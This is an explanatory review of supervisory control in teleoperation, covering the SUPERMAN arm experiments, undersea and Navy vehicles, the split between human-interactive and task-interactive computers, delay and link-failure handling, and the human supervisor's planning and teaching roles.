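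Remote work was difficult even without a delay. Whitney cites an estimate by Raymond Goertz that skilled operators with the best force-reflecting arms worked at a tenth to a quarter of the speed of bare hands. Hill and Bliss suggested one way to combine the operator's judgement with the computer's speed. The operator finds a block on the television screen and steers the arm to it, and a routine centres the block in the jaws. While the operator directs the arm to its next position, another routine adjusts the pressure of the jaws to keep the block from falling.

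Neither experiment tested this reasoning properly. Hill and Bliss measured how long the job took, not how often the arm dropped or struck something. McCandlish counted crushed and toppled blocks among his failed runs, but without a delay there were so few failures of any kind that the routines had almost nothing to improve. The need for fast reactions also justifies giving the computer only limited independence. A computer can prevent further damage by stopping the arm on contact, but someone still has to decide whether to go around the obstacle, push it aside or give up. Whitney therefore let the remote computer take only stop-gap actions after a collision, and had the system call on the operator when it could not recover by itself.

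## Why was supervisory control tried under the sea, and did it work?

Ferrell and Sheridan first proposed supervisory control for work in space. In 1978 Sheridan and his MIT colleagues argued that undersea work needed it too. Divers were reaching their limits and could go deeper only at serious risk and with a lot of support equipment. Murky water made this worse, because divers who could hardly see took longer to finish a job and then had to decompress for longer. The death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was already alarming.

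A crewed submersible protects people from the pressure, but Brooks and Sheridan pointed out that the occupants cannot feel, hear or handle anything outside except through equipment in the hull, so their main contribution is to look. By 1978, television cameras could see in dimmer light than the human eye, and sonar could form pictures in water too cloudy for cameras or eyes. The occupants still had better depth perception and a wider view, but a vehicle that carried them needed a pressure hull and life support, which made it much more expensive. Diving also put the occupants in danger, and Brooks and Sheridan cite accounts of 39 emergencies, involving 22 submersibles, that threatened or cost lives.

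Brooks and Sheridan estimated that, for underwater welding at depths beyond about 40 metres, uncrewed vehicles cost less per hour on the bottom than any alternative. However, divers worked about four times as fast as mechanical arms, so an arm saved money only if it cost less than a quarter as much per hour as a diver. Engineers therefore had good reason to make remote arms faster.

Ordinary automation could not handle many undersea jobs, because they are different each time. Nobody had a fully autonomous robot that could cope with them, or knew how to build one. The MIT group also thought that undersea systems should be designed cautiously, since failures were so costly. But computers were becoming smaller and cheaper, so the group proposed adding a modest amount of computer help to existing teleoperators and leaving the planning and the harder decisions to a person. They expected computers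 to take over more human functions eventually. They predicted that this would put greater demands on the functions left to people, and so increase the need for better interaction between people and computers.

Vehicles without a cable were another reason to use supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan put the capacity of a sound link at 30,000 bits per second, compared with 300,000 for a coaxial cable and three million for an optical fibre. They thought removing the cable was worth this loss of capacity only if the operator could send short coded instructions instead of steering the arm by hand. The vehicle would also need to be able to continue the task, stop or return to the surface on its own if it lost contact.

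### How SUPERMAN worked

Brooks built SUPERMAN around a modified Argonne E-2, the type of master-slave arm that Black had used. A minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory controlled the arm. The hand had no touch sensors, so the computer estimated the force on it from the torques at the joints.

The operator could choose among six kinds of manual control, four of which Brooks later tested:

- With switches, the operator moved the arm in one direction, or turned it about one axis, at a set speed.
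- With a joystick, the operator could vary the speed by pushing the stick further. The joystick moved the hand in three directions, and the master arm served as a second joystick for turning it.
- With master-slave control without force feedback, the slave copied the position of the master, but the operator could not feel what the slave touched.
- With master-slave control with force feedback, the master also pushed back on the operator's hand.

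The other two combined position control with speed control. In one, the slave copied small movements of the master, but pushing the master past a boundary made it control the slave's speed, like a joystick.

SUPERMAN had six computer states, which determined what the operator could do. In STANDBY, the operator moved the arm by hand or started a stored program. The operator entered a new program in DEFINE and changed it in EDIT. In EXECUTE, the computer ran the program and suspended manual control. STOP halted the arm. The operator could enter TAKEOVER at any time during a program by pulling on the master or using the joystick or switches.

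The master stayed still while the computer moved the slave, so their positions differed when the operator took over with the master. If the slave had immediately copied the master's position, it would have jumped. The computer therefore kept the difference at first, then gradually removed it while the operator worked.

The operator taught the arm a position by moving it there by hand and pressing a button. One button recorded a position where the arm should stop, and another recorded a position it should pass through. A third recorded the master's position ten times a second, so that the arm could repeat a continuous movement. Other buttons opened the jaws, closed them with a chosen force, or made the program branch. Each button clicked and beeped, and the command appeared on a screen. The operator set quantities such as force and distance with a knob.

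Some recorded positions were always correct. The tool rack was fixed to the base of the arm, so the arm could fetch a tool by repeating the same joint movements. But a nut might be anywhere. An operator might teach the program on a bolt that points east, with the hand pulling the nut 5 cm east. If the next bolt points north, the hand has to pull north. The program therefore has to store the movement relative to the nut, as 5 cm straight back.

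The computer did this with matrices. Let H₀ be the matrix that converts coordinates measured from the hand, in its starting position, into coordinates measured from the vehicle. Let Hₖ be the same matrix for the kth position the operator records. The computer stores:

Rₖ = H₀⁻¹Hₖ

This describes the recorded position as seen from the starting position, wherever the vehicle happens to be. When the operator places the hand on another nut, the starting matrix becomes H₀′, and the computer calculates the new position:

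Hₖ′ = H₀′Rₖ

The computer then works out the joint angles that will bring the hand to each position. If the arm cannot reach one of the positions, the computer cancels the program. The operator finds the nut and lines up the hand, so the computer does not have to recognise anything in a picture. Brooks and Sheridan thought that image processing was too complicated, unreliable and expensive for this purpose, and probably would be for many years.

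### The nut-removal program

The whole program has 14 lines. The numbers for force and distance are in the system's own units.

| Line | Command | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | The computer measures positions from where the operator has placed the hand |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | The loop starts here |
| 3 | DPATH | The hand goes to the recorded position on the nut |
| 4 | GRASP, 200 | The jaws close with a force of 200 |
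| 5 | DPATH | The hand goes to the second recorded position, half a turn further round |
| 6 | INCREMENT Y | The hand pulls back by 300 |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | If the resistance is above 100, the computer carries out line 8; otherwise it skips line 8 |
| 8 | GO TO 2 | The nut is still on the bolt, so the program jumps to line 10 |
| 9 | GO TO 3 | The nut is free, so the program jumps to line 14 |
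| 10 | LABEL 2 | The steps for another turn start here |
| 11 | INCREMENT Y | The hand moves forward by 300, which undoes the pull |
| 12 | OPEN | The jaws let go |
| 13 | GO TO 1 | The program returns to line 2 |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | The program ends with the nut in the jaws |

The program repeats its loop until the hand meets too little resistance on a pull, without counting turns. For a nut that needs six full turns, the hand goes round the loop 12 times. The operator can therefore use the same program on a longer bolt.

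The threshold in line 7 has to suit the arm. If it is too low, friction in the joints may look like resistance from the bolt, and the hand will keep turning after the nut is free. If it is too high, the program may end while the thread still holds the nut, and the next movement would pull against the bolt. SUPERMAN had some protection against this. The computer monitored the joints for excessive force and, if it detected any, stopped the program, backed the arm away and sounded an alarm. The operator then decided whether to continue.

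A second program moved the hand to a bucket and opened the jaws. It used fixed positions because the bucket was always in the same place. The operator could join the two programs and assign them to one button. At the end, the arm returned to where the operator had started it, so that the master and slave matched again before manual control resumed.

Brooks also programmed the arm to screw a bolt into a nut, which can go wrong in more ways. The computer gave the bolt one full turn and stopped if it became too hard to turn, a sign of crossed threads. It then pulled on the bolt. If there was little resistance, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise, the computer kept turning the bolt until it was tight.

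### Six tasks, with and without supervision

Brooks tested SUPERMAN on six tasks typical of undersea work:

- fetching a tool from a rack
- putting the tool back, which meant fitting it over two pins an eighth of an inch wide
- removing a nut
- picking up 13 scattered blocks and sorting them by size into two buckets
- opening or closing a valve
- filling a bucket with plastic beads, which stood in for seabed soil, using a shovel.

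The operators watched the arm on television, with one or two camera views. They did each task with the four kinds of manual control, repeating each condition five times. The comparison times for supervisory control came either from the operators doing the same task or from Brooks's calculations. Under supervisory control, the operator only had to press a button to fetch a tool. To sort the blocks, the operator moved the hand to each block and pressed a button for the correct bucket. The computer then took the block there and returned the hand to where it had picked up the block.

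Seven people took part. Brooks, the experienced operator, had more than 200 hours of practice on several arms. Four others had an average of 20 hours' practice, and two had only three hours. Brooks offered the four trained operators bonuses for the best combination of speed and accuracy. One of them was faster than Brooks after five minutes of practice, and made fewer errors.

A full set of trials would have required 1,120 runs. Brooks reduced this to 680, partly by calculating some of the supervised times. When operators removed a nut or turned a valve by hand, he timed how long they took to bring the hand to it (L) and how long they took to do the rest of the job (P). If the computer always took C seconds for the rest, the two totals would be:

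Manual time = L + P

Supervised time = L + C

If operators line up the hand just as quickly when the computer is about to take over, L is the same in both, and supervision is faster whenever C is less than P. The time excludes writing the program, as it does for the other tasks.

Brooks and Sheridan reported these results:

| Task | Manual control that supervision beat on time | Errors under supervision |
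|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | All except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer, but only slightly fewer than with master-slave |
| Returning a tool | All except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer, except compared with master-slave with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | All except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer |
| Sorting blocks | Joystick and switches | Fewer |
| Turning a valve | All four with one camera view; only the more awkward controls with two | Fewer |
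| Digging | Joystick and switches | None in the supervised run, but no advantage over master-slave |

Supervisory control saved time on every task compared with a joystick or switches, the slowest manual controls. It helped most with fetching and returning tools, where the operator did not have to line up the hand first. The least experienced operators gained more from it than the trained ones.

### The exception for force feedback

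Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervision offered little or no benefit over master-slave control when the operator had force feedback and a clear, continuous picture with no delay, but that it improved on every other kind of manual control. Their results for sorting and digging do not fully support the second claim, since master-slave control was faster than supervision on both tasks even without force feedback. Operators did not need to feel the blocks to pick them up, but force feedback mattered more when they had to fit, turn or pull something.

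*Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan's shorter account of the same experiments, explains why the computer was slower. It could in principle have copied the operator's best movement and finished just as quickly, but it had to convert coordinates, calculate paths and check forces. The operators also adapted their movements as they went, while the computer followed more rigid paths. According to the 1979 report, a faster processor would have made many of the simplifications in the programs unnecessary, so the exception was partly due to the computer Brooks had.

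It also mattered less for the vehicles that most needed supervision. Force feedback becomes unstable with a long delay, and undersea engineers had rarely used force-reflecting arms even on vehicles with cables. For many vehicles, the realistic alternative to supervision was a set of switches or a joystick, and supervision was faster than either.

The evidence on errors is less direct. For the nut and the valve, Brooks counted only the collisions that happened while the operator was lining up the hand, and used that count as the number to expect under supervisory control. This assumes that the computer would make no errors. Operators also made a new kind of error in the sorting task, sometimes pressing the wrong button and sending a block to the wrong bucket.

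### What seven operators can establish

In the experiments, a person and a small computer together did six different jobs with a real arm. Supervisory control was faster than manual control with switches or a joystick on all six, which is stronger evidence than a gain on one convenient task would be. The comparison also favored manual control in one respect, because the manual operators had a good picture and no communication delay.

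The size of the gain for an ordinary operator is much less certain. Only Brooks did the valve and digging tasks. He also supplied half of the trained operators' results for fetching tools, returning them and removing nuts, and a third of those for sorting blocks. He knew the system thoroughly because he had built it. His skill also made him faster by hand, so it did not necessarily favour supervision in the comparison. But with so few people, one unusually good operator can change an average considerably, and Brooks did not test whether the differences in times were statistically significant.

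Leaving out the programming time favoured supervision. The omission is reasonable if an operator removes hundreds of nuts with one program, but not if the job is new. If a program takes ten minutes to write and saves 30 seconds per use, the operator has to use it 20 times to recover the time spent writing it. Many undersea jobs were one-offs, so an operator would gain most by breaking them into familiar parts, such as fetching a tool or turning a valve.

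Sheridan and Verplank had suggested a way to predict when programming would be worthwhile. They expected direct control to be faster for simple tasks, but to take longer so steeply as tasks became more complex that supervision would eventually be faster, even including the time spent programming. Brooks tried to find this point by ranking the six tasks by how long they took under direct control. But the ranking depended on the controls, and removing a nut and turning a valve swapped places between the joystick and the switches. The results neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction, and Brooks and Sheridan concluded that the relationship was more complicated than a simple graph could show.

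Supervision may also have been less tiring. During the manual trials, operators complained of fatigue and boredom, so Brooks gave them rests between runs. He later realised that he had run the supervised trials one after another without noticing these complaints. Nobody had measured fatigue, and the supervised trials may simply have been shorter, so this was only a reason to do another experiment.

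### Delay, poor pictures and moving targets

Brooks had intended to test SUPERMAN with a communication delay and with infrequent pictures, but could not get either ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan expected these conditions to increase the advantage of supervision, because both would slow an operator who had to correct every movement. Their prediction is plausible, but they still listed the experiments as future work in the shorter account.

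Other MIT researchers also tested poor pictures, but with direct control. *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research* (Doelling, 1981) describes operators putting pegs in holes and removing nuts with a master-slave arm while watching video limited to 10,000 or 20,000 bits per second. Ordinary television needed about 47 million. The operators could choose between more detailed pictures and more frequent ones. At 10,000 bits per second, a picture of 128 by 128 dots in eight shades of grey takes almost five seconds to send. A picture of 64 by 64 dots in black and white takes about 0.4 seconds, which makes movement easier to follow but details harder to see.

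Operators managed to do the work and chose different settings for different tasks, though changing the settings sometimes interrupted them. The experiment shows that people can work with very little visual information, but because the operators controlled the arm directly throughout, it does not show how much supervisory control would help under the same conditions.

SUPERMAN's targets had also stayed still, but a current can move an underwater vehicle relative to its work. In another MIT experiment, researchers put the target on a table that moved back and forth in three dimensions. A computer moved the arm with the table, so the operator could work as though the target were still. Doelling reported that this made operators much faster at putting pegs in holes and tracing a rectangle, but not noticeably faster at turning a valve. The person and the computer controlled the arm at the same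 time, whereas in the nut-removal program they took turns.

### The Navy's arm

While MIT was experimenting in the laboratory, the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego was building an arm for an unmanned underwater vehicle without a cable. *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* (Bosse and Heckman, 1980) describes the vehicle, EAVE WEST, as a test bed for inspecting pipelines and other undersea structures. It was nine feet (2.7 metres) long, could dive to 2,000 feet (610 metres), and could run on its batteries for up to an hour.

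The vehicle itself already used a form of supervision. Before a dive, an operator chose a route, such as a figure of eight or a search pattern of parallel lines, and loaded it through a cable, which the crew then disconnected. During the dive, the vehicle's computer compared heading and depth with the planned values and adjusted the motors, so the operator did not have to steer. But this kind of advance planning could not help an arm deal with an object that nobody had yet found.

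The Navy planned to control the arm with one computer on the surface and another on the vehicle, as Brooks and Sheridan had described. MIT and the Navy built almost identical control systems so that software written in one laboratory would run in the other. The main reason for supervisory control was to send less data, but Bosse and Heckman also cited the MIT experiments as evidence that it made an arm more efficient.

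The arm had to be small and light, which limited what it could do. It had five independent motions: two at the shoulder, one at the elbow and two at the wrist. The designers considered a sixth, but it would have added weight and made the arm harder to control. With only five, the arm could not place its hand at every angle, so in some positions the vehicle would have to turn as well. Bosse and Heckman gave the arm's capacity as eight pounds (3.6 kg) in water.

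By October 1980, the Navy had tested the arm in the laboratory and found it suitable for experiments with supervisory control. Bosse and Heckman recommended mounting it on EAVE WEST for the next tests, and Doelling reported in July 1981 that this work was under way. The laboratory tests showed that the Navy could build a suitable arm, but not that an operator could use it to do a job on the seabed.

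### Supervising a search vehicle

By 1992, the Navy was using the same division of work in a system for searching the deep seabed. McCracken (1992), in *Advanced Unmanned Search System (AUSS) Supervisory Command, Control, and Navigation*, wrote that AUSS vehicles were meant to replace crewed vehicles and those towed on long cables. Operators on the surface interpreted the sonar and camera pictures and gave high-level commands, and computers on the vehicle worked out how to execute them.

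An operator could tell the vehicle to go to a place, hold a depth or hover a certain distance from a point. One command could also cover a whole search. In one of McCracken's examples, the vehicle scans the seabed with sonar along four parallel legs, each 2,000 feet long. In another, it takes overlapping photographs along four legs of 150 feet. The operator could pause a search and resume it later, or stop the vehicle.

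A command of this kind saves the operator a lot of steering, but every step in its program has to be right. McCracken recommended changing the photography command so that the vehicle would be pointing in the correct direction when it took the first picture. Under direct control, the operator would have had to turn the vehicle before taking the picture, but under supervisory control the designers had to include that step in the command.

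## How do two computers and nested control loops divide the work?

Brooks and Sheridan's design and the Navy's arm both had one computer on the surface and another on the vehicle. Engineers call the computer beside the supervisor the human-interactive computer and the one at the machine the task-interactive computer. The system runs from the supervisor through the human-interactive computer, the communication link, the task-interactive computer, and the arm's motors to whatever the arm is working on.

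Suppose an operator on a ship wants the arm to slide a probe along three metres of pipe to measure the metal's thickness. The probe must press on the pipe with a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram object. The operator marks the two end points on a screen and sets the force. The human-interactive computer converts the marks into coordinates, checks that the arm can reach them, and shows the planned path. Once the operator approves the path, the computer sends a short message containing the end points, the force and the speed. The task-interactive computer puts these values into its existing routine for sliding a probe along a surface, divides the path into small steps and drives the motors.

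Reports get shorter on their way back to the person. Sensors on the arm continuously measure forces and joint angles, and the task-interactive computer uses nearly all of these data immediately. It might send only that the probe has stopped at 1.8 metres because of a sideways force. The human-interactive computer then marks the place on a drawing of the pipe and displays the latest picture of it. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), describes the same route, with the human-interactive computer interpreting the person's instruction before passing it on and the machine's signals before displaying them.

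This translation is necessary because the remote machine usually starts with little or no information about which objects are which or where they are. Sheridan suggested that the operator could identify an object by naming it through the computer while touching it with a reference point on the arm or pointing a laser at it.

The Stanford Research Institute's system shows that little has to cross the link between the operator's station and the remote station. According to Hill and Bliss's *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, the system's single computer read the operator's controls sixty times a second. Each time, it put a new command into one end of a simulated delay line and took an old command out of the other end for the remote station to carry out. The instruction to open the jaws if the fingertip sensor was touching something was the four-digit number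 5157, in which the first two digits selected the test and the last two selected the action. The remote station's memory already held the routines for both, so the operator's station never had to send them.

### Where the names come from

McCandlish drew only one computer in his diagram of supervisory control, an "on-site control computer" between the person and the machine. Sheridan distinguished two kinds of computer in a report of March 1984, using a series of diagrams that add one part at a time. One diagram puts a single computer between the operator and the process, and the next splits it into a human-interactive computer and one or more task-interactive computers. He referred readers to his publications of 1982 and 1983 for examples of supervisory control, so he may have worked out parts of the scheme earlier. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy,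 1984), the report of a workshop held in Florida in February 1983, also credits the two levels to Sheridan.

The SUPERMAN report described this arrangement in 1979, before the two computers had their names. But the definition that Sheridan and his colleagues published in 1978 had only one computer, in the remote device. The abstract of Sheridan and Verplank's report of that year mentions models of how people supervise semi-autonomous systems, but not a pair of computers. Later accounts often present the ten-level scale with a diagram of the two named computers, but the diagram is therefore best credited to Sheridan's work of the 1980s.

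Not every supervised machine needs two computers. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. The operator overrides an automatic process, but a few electrical relays can carry out the command.

### Four loops

In Sheridan's diagram, a fast loop runs between the task-interactive computer and the process, and a slower one runs through the supervisor. The fast loop often contains another loop. In Hill and Bliss's remote station, a stored program set and changed each joint's target position. A simpler routine corrected the joint by subtracting its actual position from the target, multiplying the difference by a constant, and sending the result to the motor as a speed.

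The pipe inspection has the same structure. The rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not measurements from a real arm.

| Loop | What it compares | What it corrects | Assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | The measured force with 20 newtons | The arm's movement towards or away from the pipe | 100 times a second |
| Task | The probe's position and readings with the plan | The next point on the path, or whether to continue | Once a second |
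| Supervisor | The displayed results with the purpose of the inspection | The path, the force or the goal | Every five minutes |
| Rehearsal | A model's predicted result with the intended one | The instruction, before the operator sends it | As often as the operator likes |

If the probe moves at one centimetre per second, it covers the three metres in five minutes. In that time, the force loop makes 30,000 comparisons and the task loop makes 300. The supervisor makes one decision, such as whether to go back over a thin patch of metal or move on to the next section.

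The supervisor's loop also has faster and slower parts. Sheridan and Hennessy place small adjustments during monitoring in a short loop and interventions with new instructions in a longer one. In the longest loop, the supervisor learns from the results to plan better next time.

The rehearsal loop uses a planning simulator that Sheridan proposed. Unlike a predictor display, the simulator sends each command only to a model, not to the remote machine, until the operator is satisfied with the result. The operator could try three paths around a valve in a minute, even if the link took ten minutes to deliver one. Sheridan suggested that the simulator could follow the real machine's movements, so that each rehearsal would start from the present situation. He also thought it might help operators decide, in each new situation, what to do by hand and what to give to the computer.

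### When the link is slow

A slow link does not affect the force loop because none of the loop's signals use it. Suppose the probe is mounted on a spring that shortens by one millimetre for every 10 newtons, so a force of 20 newtons shortens it by two millimetres. If a current then carries the vehicle away from the pipe at five millimetres per second and nothing corrects for it, the probe loses contact after 0.4 seconds. An operator with a ten-second round-trip delay would see the drift too late to prevent this.

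The force loop can correct the drift by moving the arm at a speed proportional to the error. If K is again the fraction of the error corrected per second, the arm keeps up with the vehicle once the error reaches:

error = drift speed ÷ K

With a K of 10, the error settles at half a millimetre. The force drops from 20 newtons to 15, but the probe stays on the pipe. The calculation doesn't include the link's delay, so the result is the same whether that delay is ten seconds or ten minutes.

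If the operator tried to control the force through the ten-second link, the stability limit for continuous correction would keep K below about 0.16. The error would then have to grow to more than 30 millimetres before the arm could keep up, but the spring has a margin of only two millimetres.

Whether a delay is long or short therefore depends on how quickly the machine responds. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, compares the delay with the machine's time constant, the time it takes to complete about two-thirds of a change. A two-second delay hardly matters if the time constant is half a minute, but is overwhelming if the time constant is half a second. O'Brien controlled a robot over a computer network with delays of more than 40 times its time constant. The operator chose tasks such as touching an object, measuring its stiffness or following its surface,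 and the robot carried them out using its own sensors.

Each instruction should cover enough work to justify the delay before the next one takes effect. If a job takes one second and the operator then waits ten seconds for the next instruction to take effect, the machine works for only 9% of the time. If each instruction covers five minutes of work, it works for 97% of the time. O'Brien complained that many designers gave their robots general-purpose tasks without fitting them to the delay. O'Brien also reports two further conditions from Sheridan: the machine must be trustworthy, and disturbances that need the supervisor's attention must be slow. For example, a five-minute instruction is no use if the pipe is likely to move after one minute.

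### When the link fails

The force loop also keeps running if the link breaks, which can be dangerous. The arm might keep pressing against a pipe after the operator has seen the pipe crack and ordered a stop. The task-interactive computer therefore needs a way to detect that messages have stopped, and instructions for what to do next.

Freezing, the obvious response, isn't always safe. If the arm locks its joints while the probe is touching the pipe, and the current pushes the vehicle towards the pipe at five millimetres per second, the force grows by 50 newtons every second. It would be safer to back the probe away first and then hold the vehicle clear of the pipe. An arm holding up a heavy section of pipe might instead have to keep its grip. The right default depends on the job, so the supervisor has to be able to set it along with the instruction.

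A simple counter can enforce the time limit. Hill and Bliss's remote station had one that went down by one every sixtieth of a second, and an instruction that tested whether it had reached zero. Their programs used it for timed waits. Such a counter could also detect a broken link. If every message from the operator reset it to 1,800, it would reach zero after 30 seconds of silence. O'Brien similarly gave his robot a default behaviour, to achieve what he called supervisory stability.

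A link that loses only some messages can make the arm repeat a movement. If the arm moves ten centimetres to the left as instructed but its report is lost, the operator may send the instruction again, and the arm will move another ten centimetres. Numbering each instruction lets the task-interactive computer ignore the repeat. An expiry time on each instruction prevents the arm from carrying it out late, after the vehicle has moved.

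*Telerobotics*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, notes that computer networks often have changing delays and lose data, both of which can easily destabilise force feedback to an operator. The local force loop avoids this problem, but the supervisor's picture of the site can still be out of date. When a broken link recovers, the machine should report its state before it accepts a new instruction.

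Even people who work close to a process need some automatic protection. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic safeguards respond to extreme faults by starting emergency measures such as injecting coolant. Operators then take follow-up actions. They also handle less threatening faults themselves.

### One supervisor and several machines

While the task-interactive computer moves the probe along the pipe, the operator can instruct another vehicle. Sheridan's 1984 diagram allows for this by connecting one human-interactive computer to many task-interactive computers. Sheridan and Hennessy describe this fanning out as a proven principle in physical and biological systems. They add that the hierarchy can have more than two levels, so a computer that supervises several machines may itself have a computer above it.

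The number of machines depends on how much attention each one needs. Suppose each inspection takes five minutes, and the operator needs 60 seconds to check a vehicle's results and prepare its next instruction. Returning to a vehicle after working on the others takes another 15 seconds, because the operator has to remember what it was doing. If the operator prepares each instruction before the previous one ends, the limit is:

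300 ÷ (60 + 15) = 4 vehicles

With a fifth vehicle, a full round takes 375 seconds, so each vehicle stands idle for 75 seconds per round. The operator could manage five if they didn't need 15 seconds to remember what each vehicle was doing. A display that shows this may therefore be as useful as a faster link.

The operator can manage at most four vehicles, and only when everything goes well, since four leave no time for anything unexpected. If all four stop at once and each needs 75 seconds, the last one waits 225 seconds before the operator looks at it. Its task-interactive computer has to keep it safe until then, as it would if the link had failed. Sheridan therefore treats distance and sharing one station among several machines as two causes of the same gap between the computers. A supervisor in the same room as ten machines can still be slow to respond to any one of them.

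Machines that affect one another need more of the operator's attention. Four vehicles inspecting separate pipes are four jobs, but if they work close together, the operator also has to consider six pairs that might collide. Sheridan and Hennessy expected a system to become more complex as its parts became more closely coupled and as information took longer to travel through it.

They also accepted that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once. They wanted the system to give the supervisor exactly the information needed for each decision and to flag possible faults. But deciding in advance what a supervisor needs is hard. The separation between levels hides details that the supervisor can usually ignore, but Sheridan and Hennessy warned that this separation can make the state of the system very hard to work out when something goes wrong.

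### When the models disagree

Every part of the system that makes decisions depends on some model of the task. The human-interactive computer might have a drawing of the pipe, and the task-interactive computer might have an estimate of where the probe is. The operator has a mental model of the pipe and of how the arm behaves. The main difficulty with the architecture is that any of these models can be wrong, and in different ways.

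Suppose a bracket holds the pipe in place but is missing from the drawing. The human-interactive computer plans a straight path through the bracket, and a rehearsal shows no problem because the simulator uses the same drawing. When the arm meets the bracket, the task-interactive computer detects a sideways force and stops. The operator, who can see only a blurred picture, may conclude that the arm has a fault. A rehearsal can reveal only problems that its model includes, so it cannot replace the sensors at the machine.

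Sheridan distinguished a model's certainty from its accuracy. He measured a model's "knowledge" in bits, by how much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a valve could be in any of four positions. If the model assigns them equal probability, its knowledge is zero. If it assigns a probability of 1 to one position, its knowledge is two bits, even if the valve is in another position. Sheridan remarked that people and machines can both act with certainty and be wrong.

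To measure the error, he compared the model's probabilities with a reference, which could be the truth or another model. One of his two formulas, with logarithms to base 2, is:

C = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to state i, qᵢ is the reference probability, and a larger C means a worse match. Suppose a computer gives a 97% probability to the valve being closed and 1% to each of the other three positions. By Sheridan's measure, it has about 1.76 bits of knowledge. C is 0.04 if the valve is closed but 6.6 if it is open, much worse than the score of 2 for a model that treats all four positions as equally likely.

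If the computer gives the true position a probability of zero, C is infinite. Sheridan pointed out that no amount of evidence can then correct the model by the usual rule for updating probabilities, because zero times anything is zero. The missing bracket is a practical example, because a computer whose model does not include brackets can only attribute the sideways force to something else, such as rust.

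The formula is harder to apply to the operator, because nobody can read out a person's mental model as a list of probabilities. In a piece for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan called the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive" and said some might think it impossible.

Sheridan and Hennessy include a diagram of what can go wrong when the operator's knowledge and the human-interactive computer's model cover different parts of the machine. The computer may have an option the operator doesn't know about, such as turning the wrist the long way round to avoid a cable. If it uses this option without explanation, the operator will think the computer has made an error. In other cases, the computer's model leaves out some property of the machine that the operator only partly understands, so taking over by hand has unintended effects. The operator may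 also ask for something the machine cannot do.

A report that the job is finished may mean that the task-interactive computer measured the result, or only that it sent all the commands to the motors. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that the two can look the same to a supervisor, who sees everything through the computer. The supervisor needs to know which happened, because only a measurement would show that the probe had slipped off the pipe halfway along.

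Giving the operator more information doesn't necessarily bring the models closer together. The human-interactive computer could use all the sensor readings to calculate the probability of every possible state of the machine, but Sheridan noted research in which operators simplified such information by estimating averages and ignoring the rest. This can be a serious error. If a vehicle is equally likely to be a metre to the left or right of a post, its average position is at the post, where the vehicle cannot be.

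### How telerobots use the design now

Niemeyer and colleagues place supervisory control at one end of a range, with direct control at the other and shared control in between. In shared control, a person steers while the system makes automatic corrections based on local sensors. Many real systems combine all three, so operators can command individual movements as well as state goals.

The Mars rovers use the older arrangement almost unchanged. Signals take several minutes to arrive, so the operator sets the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1993, had a round-trip signal delay of six to seven seconds. It used local sensor feedback and predictive displays, and its designers did not include force feedback to the operator in the control loop.

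*Exploring EID for Future ROV Capabilities*, by Fay, Roberts and Stanton, distinguishes autonomous undersea vehicles from remotely operated ones. Autonomous vehicles pursue goals that people program in advance. Remotely operated vehicles still need a person to control them, but how much control they need depends on the mode of operation.

A fast link allows a different division of work. ROKVISS, a German robotic arm that operated outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct connection to its operators on the ground with a delay of only about 20 milliseconds. The operators could feel the forces on the arm as they moved it, so they were part of the force loop.

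## What does a human supervisor do?

When a computer controls a machine's movements, the person still has five jobs: planning the work, teaching the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Suppose an operator has to check a weld on an oil platform's leg for cracks. The machine's arm has to brush barnacles and weed off the weld, then slide a probe along it. The task-interactive computer has a routine for each step, but the operator decides how to use these routines and whether to trust the results.

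### Planning

Sheridan and Hennessy define planning as deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. The operator has to know what the inspection is for, what the arm can do, and how much time and power are available. The human-interactive computer can help by looking up stored information or rehearsing an action on a model.

Operators often cannot say what they want until they know what is possible. Suppose the weld is four metres long and the vehicle's battery lasts 30 minutes. Each metre takes six minutes to brush, then three minutes to probe for a detailed scan or a minute and a half for a coarse one. Brushing the whole weld and scanning it in detail would take 36 minutes, so the operator has to choose between a coarse scan of all four metres and a detailed scan of 3.3 metres.

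Sheridan described a method by Wierzbicki and colleagues that helps with such choices. The operator names a target result and says which changes would improve on it and roughly how much each one matters. The computer then returns the best result it can achieve for that target. The operator can try other targets until satisfied, without having to compare impossible or unwanted results. The method requires the computer to have data on all the limits. If the data omit the time needed to turn the vehicle, the plan will fail under water.

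A person and a computer can also plan different parts of the same job. Leon Charny, a doctoral student whose early experiments Sheridan reports, asked people to find the path with the largest total reward through a grid of possible positions at successive moments, moving only between neighbouring positions. The brightness of each square indicated its reward. People did not do well when they chose the whole path by eye, or when they chose a few points and the computer joined them by always taking the largest next reward. They did much better when the computer calculated the best path between their chosen points. At the weld, the operator might similarly choose the places most likely to have cracked and let the computer plan the movements between them.

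### Teaching

In teaching, the operator turns the plan into instructions the computer can carry out, including when to stop. Some instructions are symbolic, such as typed commands and labelled buttons. Others are analogic, meaning the operator makes a movement with the same shape as the one the machine should make. SUPERMAN's operators used both kinds to record positions. For the weld, the operator might guide the brush to each end, then type the force and the number of passes.

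The operator also has to know how the computer will interpret an instruction. A diver told to brush a weld until it is clean knows that the inspector needs to see bare metal. A computer needs a test for cleanness, such as the proportion of the picture that looks like metal. If the test accepts a thin film of weed, the computer will stop the arm too early and report that the job is finished.

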